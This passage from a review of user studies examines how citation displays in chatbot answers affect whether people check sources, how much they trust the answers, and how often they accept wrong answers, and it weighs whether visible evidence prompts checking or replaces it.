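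| Display | Where the card appears | Hovers per person | Seconds spent reading sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible | In a list that the reader has to open | 24 | 69 |
| Hover card | Beside the citation, when the cursor is on it | 23 | 23 |
| Footer | Below the answer | 36 | 41 |
| Sidebar | Next to the sentence that cites it | 41 | 52 |

People hovered more when the cards were always visible, though some of those hovers may have been accidental. In every version, they clicked through to read a source less than once per round of conversation, despite a tutorial video about the sources and a requirement to cite at least four in each essay.

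The hover card made it easiest to glance at a source without leaving the sentence, and people who had it spent the least time reading sources. The snippet may have given them enough information, or it may have led them to stop reading too soon. The study doesn't show which, because it didn't record whether people noticed claims that their sources didn't support.

The display had no significant effect on trust, but it did affect the essays, which a language model graded for critical thinking. People with the sidebar combined sources less well than people with the collapsible list when the chatbot cited few, but better when it cited many. He and Liu's coefficients imply that the two displays would do equally well at about 22 citations. Participants saw about 26 on average, so the sidebar's benefit at a typical number of citations was small.

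### Trust in citations that support nothing

If people rarely look at sources, a useless citation might reassure them as much as a good one. Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested this with 303 people in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025). Each person asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some people got citations to pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others got random pages from earlier participants' questions.

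Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for people's backgrounds, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, a gain of only 0.13 over no citations.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but a gain of 0.13 is small enough to be due to chance. Their regression also treats the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The data support the weaker conclusion that citations raise trust somewhat and random ones raise it less, if at all.

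Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%. "Checking" meant moving the cursor over a citation to see the page's address, not reading the page. When people checked random citations, they gave the answers an average rating of 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Seeing an irrelevant address may have cancelled the reassurance a citation provides. But people also tended to check answers they trusted less, and the experiment can't show whether distrust led to the check or the check caused the distrust. Seeing a random citation did not lower people's trust in later answers.

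*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that citations reassure people regardless of quality. The researchers showed 4,927 people, a sample representative of US adults, text from Google's AI Overviews for nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some people saw the text with reference links and others without. Among those who saw links, the researchers randomly varied whether the links were valid or were invented, broken or otherwise wrong.

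Links raised people's trust in the text and their willingness to share it, and invalid links did so as much as valid ones. Most participants apparently either did not notice the invalid links or did not trust the answer less because of them. The second response is somewhat reasonable, since the text was the same in both cases and an invalid link doesn't make a statement false. The effect on trust was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions.

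People with links also clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw the same AI text without links. Some extra clicks are unsurprising because there was more to click on. But if people had simply taken the links as a sign that they could stop, they should have spent less time on the results.

### Some people always check and others never do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) measured checking more directly. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, with working links. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones. People could click a button to open a Google search or use any other source. With their consent, a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

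| Questions for which a person opened an ordinary web page | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 82 | 41% |
| One to five | 54 | 27% |
| None | 63 | 32% |

The chatbot's accuracy had no measurable effect on whether people checked its answers. People who trusted chatbots more opened fewer outside sources, but the researchers measured trust after the task, so some people may have kept their trust because they hadn't discovered a wrong answer. People checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. The experiment encouraged checking, with a search button on every page and a small payment for each correct answer, so the 41% checking rate is probably higher than in everyday use.

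Only about 1% of the ordinary pages people opened came from links the chatbot supplied. Almost everyone who checked an answer ran their own search, which is a sensible way to find out whether the answer is true but doesn't use the attribution at all.

Using another AI tool made people more accurate, but opening more web pages did not. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web pages conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading one in the search results. For example, it gave 2000 instead of 2009 as the year a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. A highlighted passage giving 2000 would have supported the wrong answer.

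Surveys also suggest that people check selectively. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users. Most said that they verify answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking elsewhere or inspecting the sources. Regular checking seems to be less common. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites one survey in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and another in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it.

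Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and found that 11% deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation. One respondent trusted ChatGPT completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but less when the answer had to be correct. Most laboratory tasks have no consequences outside the study, so participants may check answers less than they would if a mistake had serious consequences.

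Readers also check answers in ways that clicks don't record. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), an analysis of 489,283 exchanges with chatbots, counts a user's reply such as "Where does it say that?" as a check.

### When sources reduced overreliance

Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer from an AI system. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured it, which trust ratings don't do. Its 308 participants received difficult factual questions together with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Each person saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without clickable sources. The explanations and sources came from ChatGPT and Perplexity, so they had realistic flaws.

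Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong. Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Li and Aral's. In Li and Aral's experiment, the AI's text stayed the same, and an invalid link gave readers nothing to compare it with. Kim and colleagues used questions with definite answers, and readers could learn from a source that Theta was wrong. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. They were less likely to rely on its wrong answers when the sources contained helpful information.

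When shown sources, an explanation or both, people were more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Sources may therefore have discouraged further questions, even though they also helped people reject wrong answers.

### Does visible evidence prompt checking or replace it?

One reading of these studies is that people rarely check because it takes too much effort. If so, making checking easier should lead to more checks and fewer accepted errors. The other is that people take visible evidence as a sign that someone has already checked, or that they could check if they wanted to. Then better-looking evidence should raise trust and confidence whatever its quality, and people should accept at least as many errors as before.

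In an interview for the study by Warren and colleagues, one participant took a label saying that a chatbot was highly confident to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." A green mark beside a claim, or a highlighted passage, might reassure readers in the same way.

| Result | If effort is the obstacle | If evidence reassures |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones (Li and Aral) | Fits if few people followed the links | Fits |
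| People with links spent more time on the results (Li and Aral) | Fits | Does not fit |
| Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers (Kim and colleagues) | Fits | Does not fit |
| People with hover cards read sources the least (He and Liu) | Fits if the snippet was enough | Fits if the snippet made them stop |
| SymGen's links made checks faster but caught no more errors | Fits only in part | Fits, as confidence rose slightly |
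| Trust fell with PaperTrail, but editing did not increase (Martin-Boyle and colleagues) | Does not fit | Does not fit |

The result from Kim and colleagues deserves the most weight because theirs is the largest of these experiments that counted how often people accepted wrong answers. It is strong evidence against the idea that sources only reassure readers. But the sources were ordinary links, so the result doesn't show that more precise pointers would work better.

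PaperTrail fits neither account well. Its evidence made people more skeptical instead of reassuring them about the model. It also handled much of the search for problems, yet people did not make more changes. One explanation is that finding a problem is only part of the effort. To repair the draft, the researchers using PaperTrail still had to understand an unfamiliar paper, decide whether a missing claim mattered and write a new sentence. The delays and the crowded screen may also have offset the effort the tool saved.

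Both effects could also occur in the same group of readers. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of people accept a wrong answer when it comes without evidence. Visible evidence reassures those who don't look at it, so 65% of them accept the answer. Of those who do look, only 30% accept it. If *q* is the share of people who look, the share who accept the wrong answer is

0.30*q* + 0.65(1 − *q*)

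This is below 60% if *q* is more than one in seven. If the evidence is less useful and 55% of those who look at it still accept the answer, more than half of readers have to look at it for it to help overall.

Localized attribution could raise *q* by making it easier to look at the source. It could also change how many of the people who look are misled. Highlighting the sentence that contradicts the answer would reduce that number, but a highlight that leaves out a qualification would increase it. So would one that makes a wrong answer more convincing, as the highlights in HoT tended to do.

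How often people check the evidence differs greatly between studies. Ding and colleagues recorded a check on about 10% of cited answers. At that rate, slightly more people in the first version of the example would accept the wrong answer (61.5%) than if there were no evidence. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 68% of people opened at least one ordinary web page, but the chatbot had cited hardly any of those pages.
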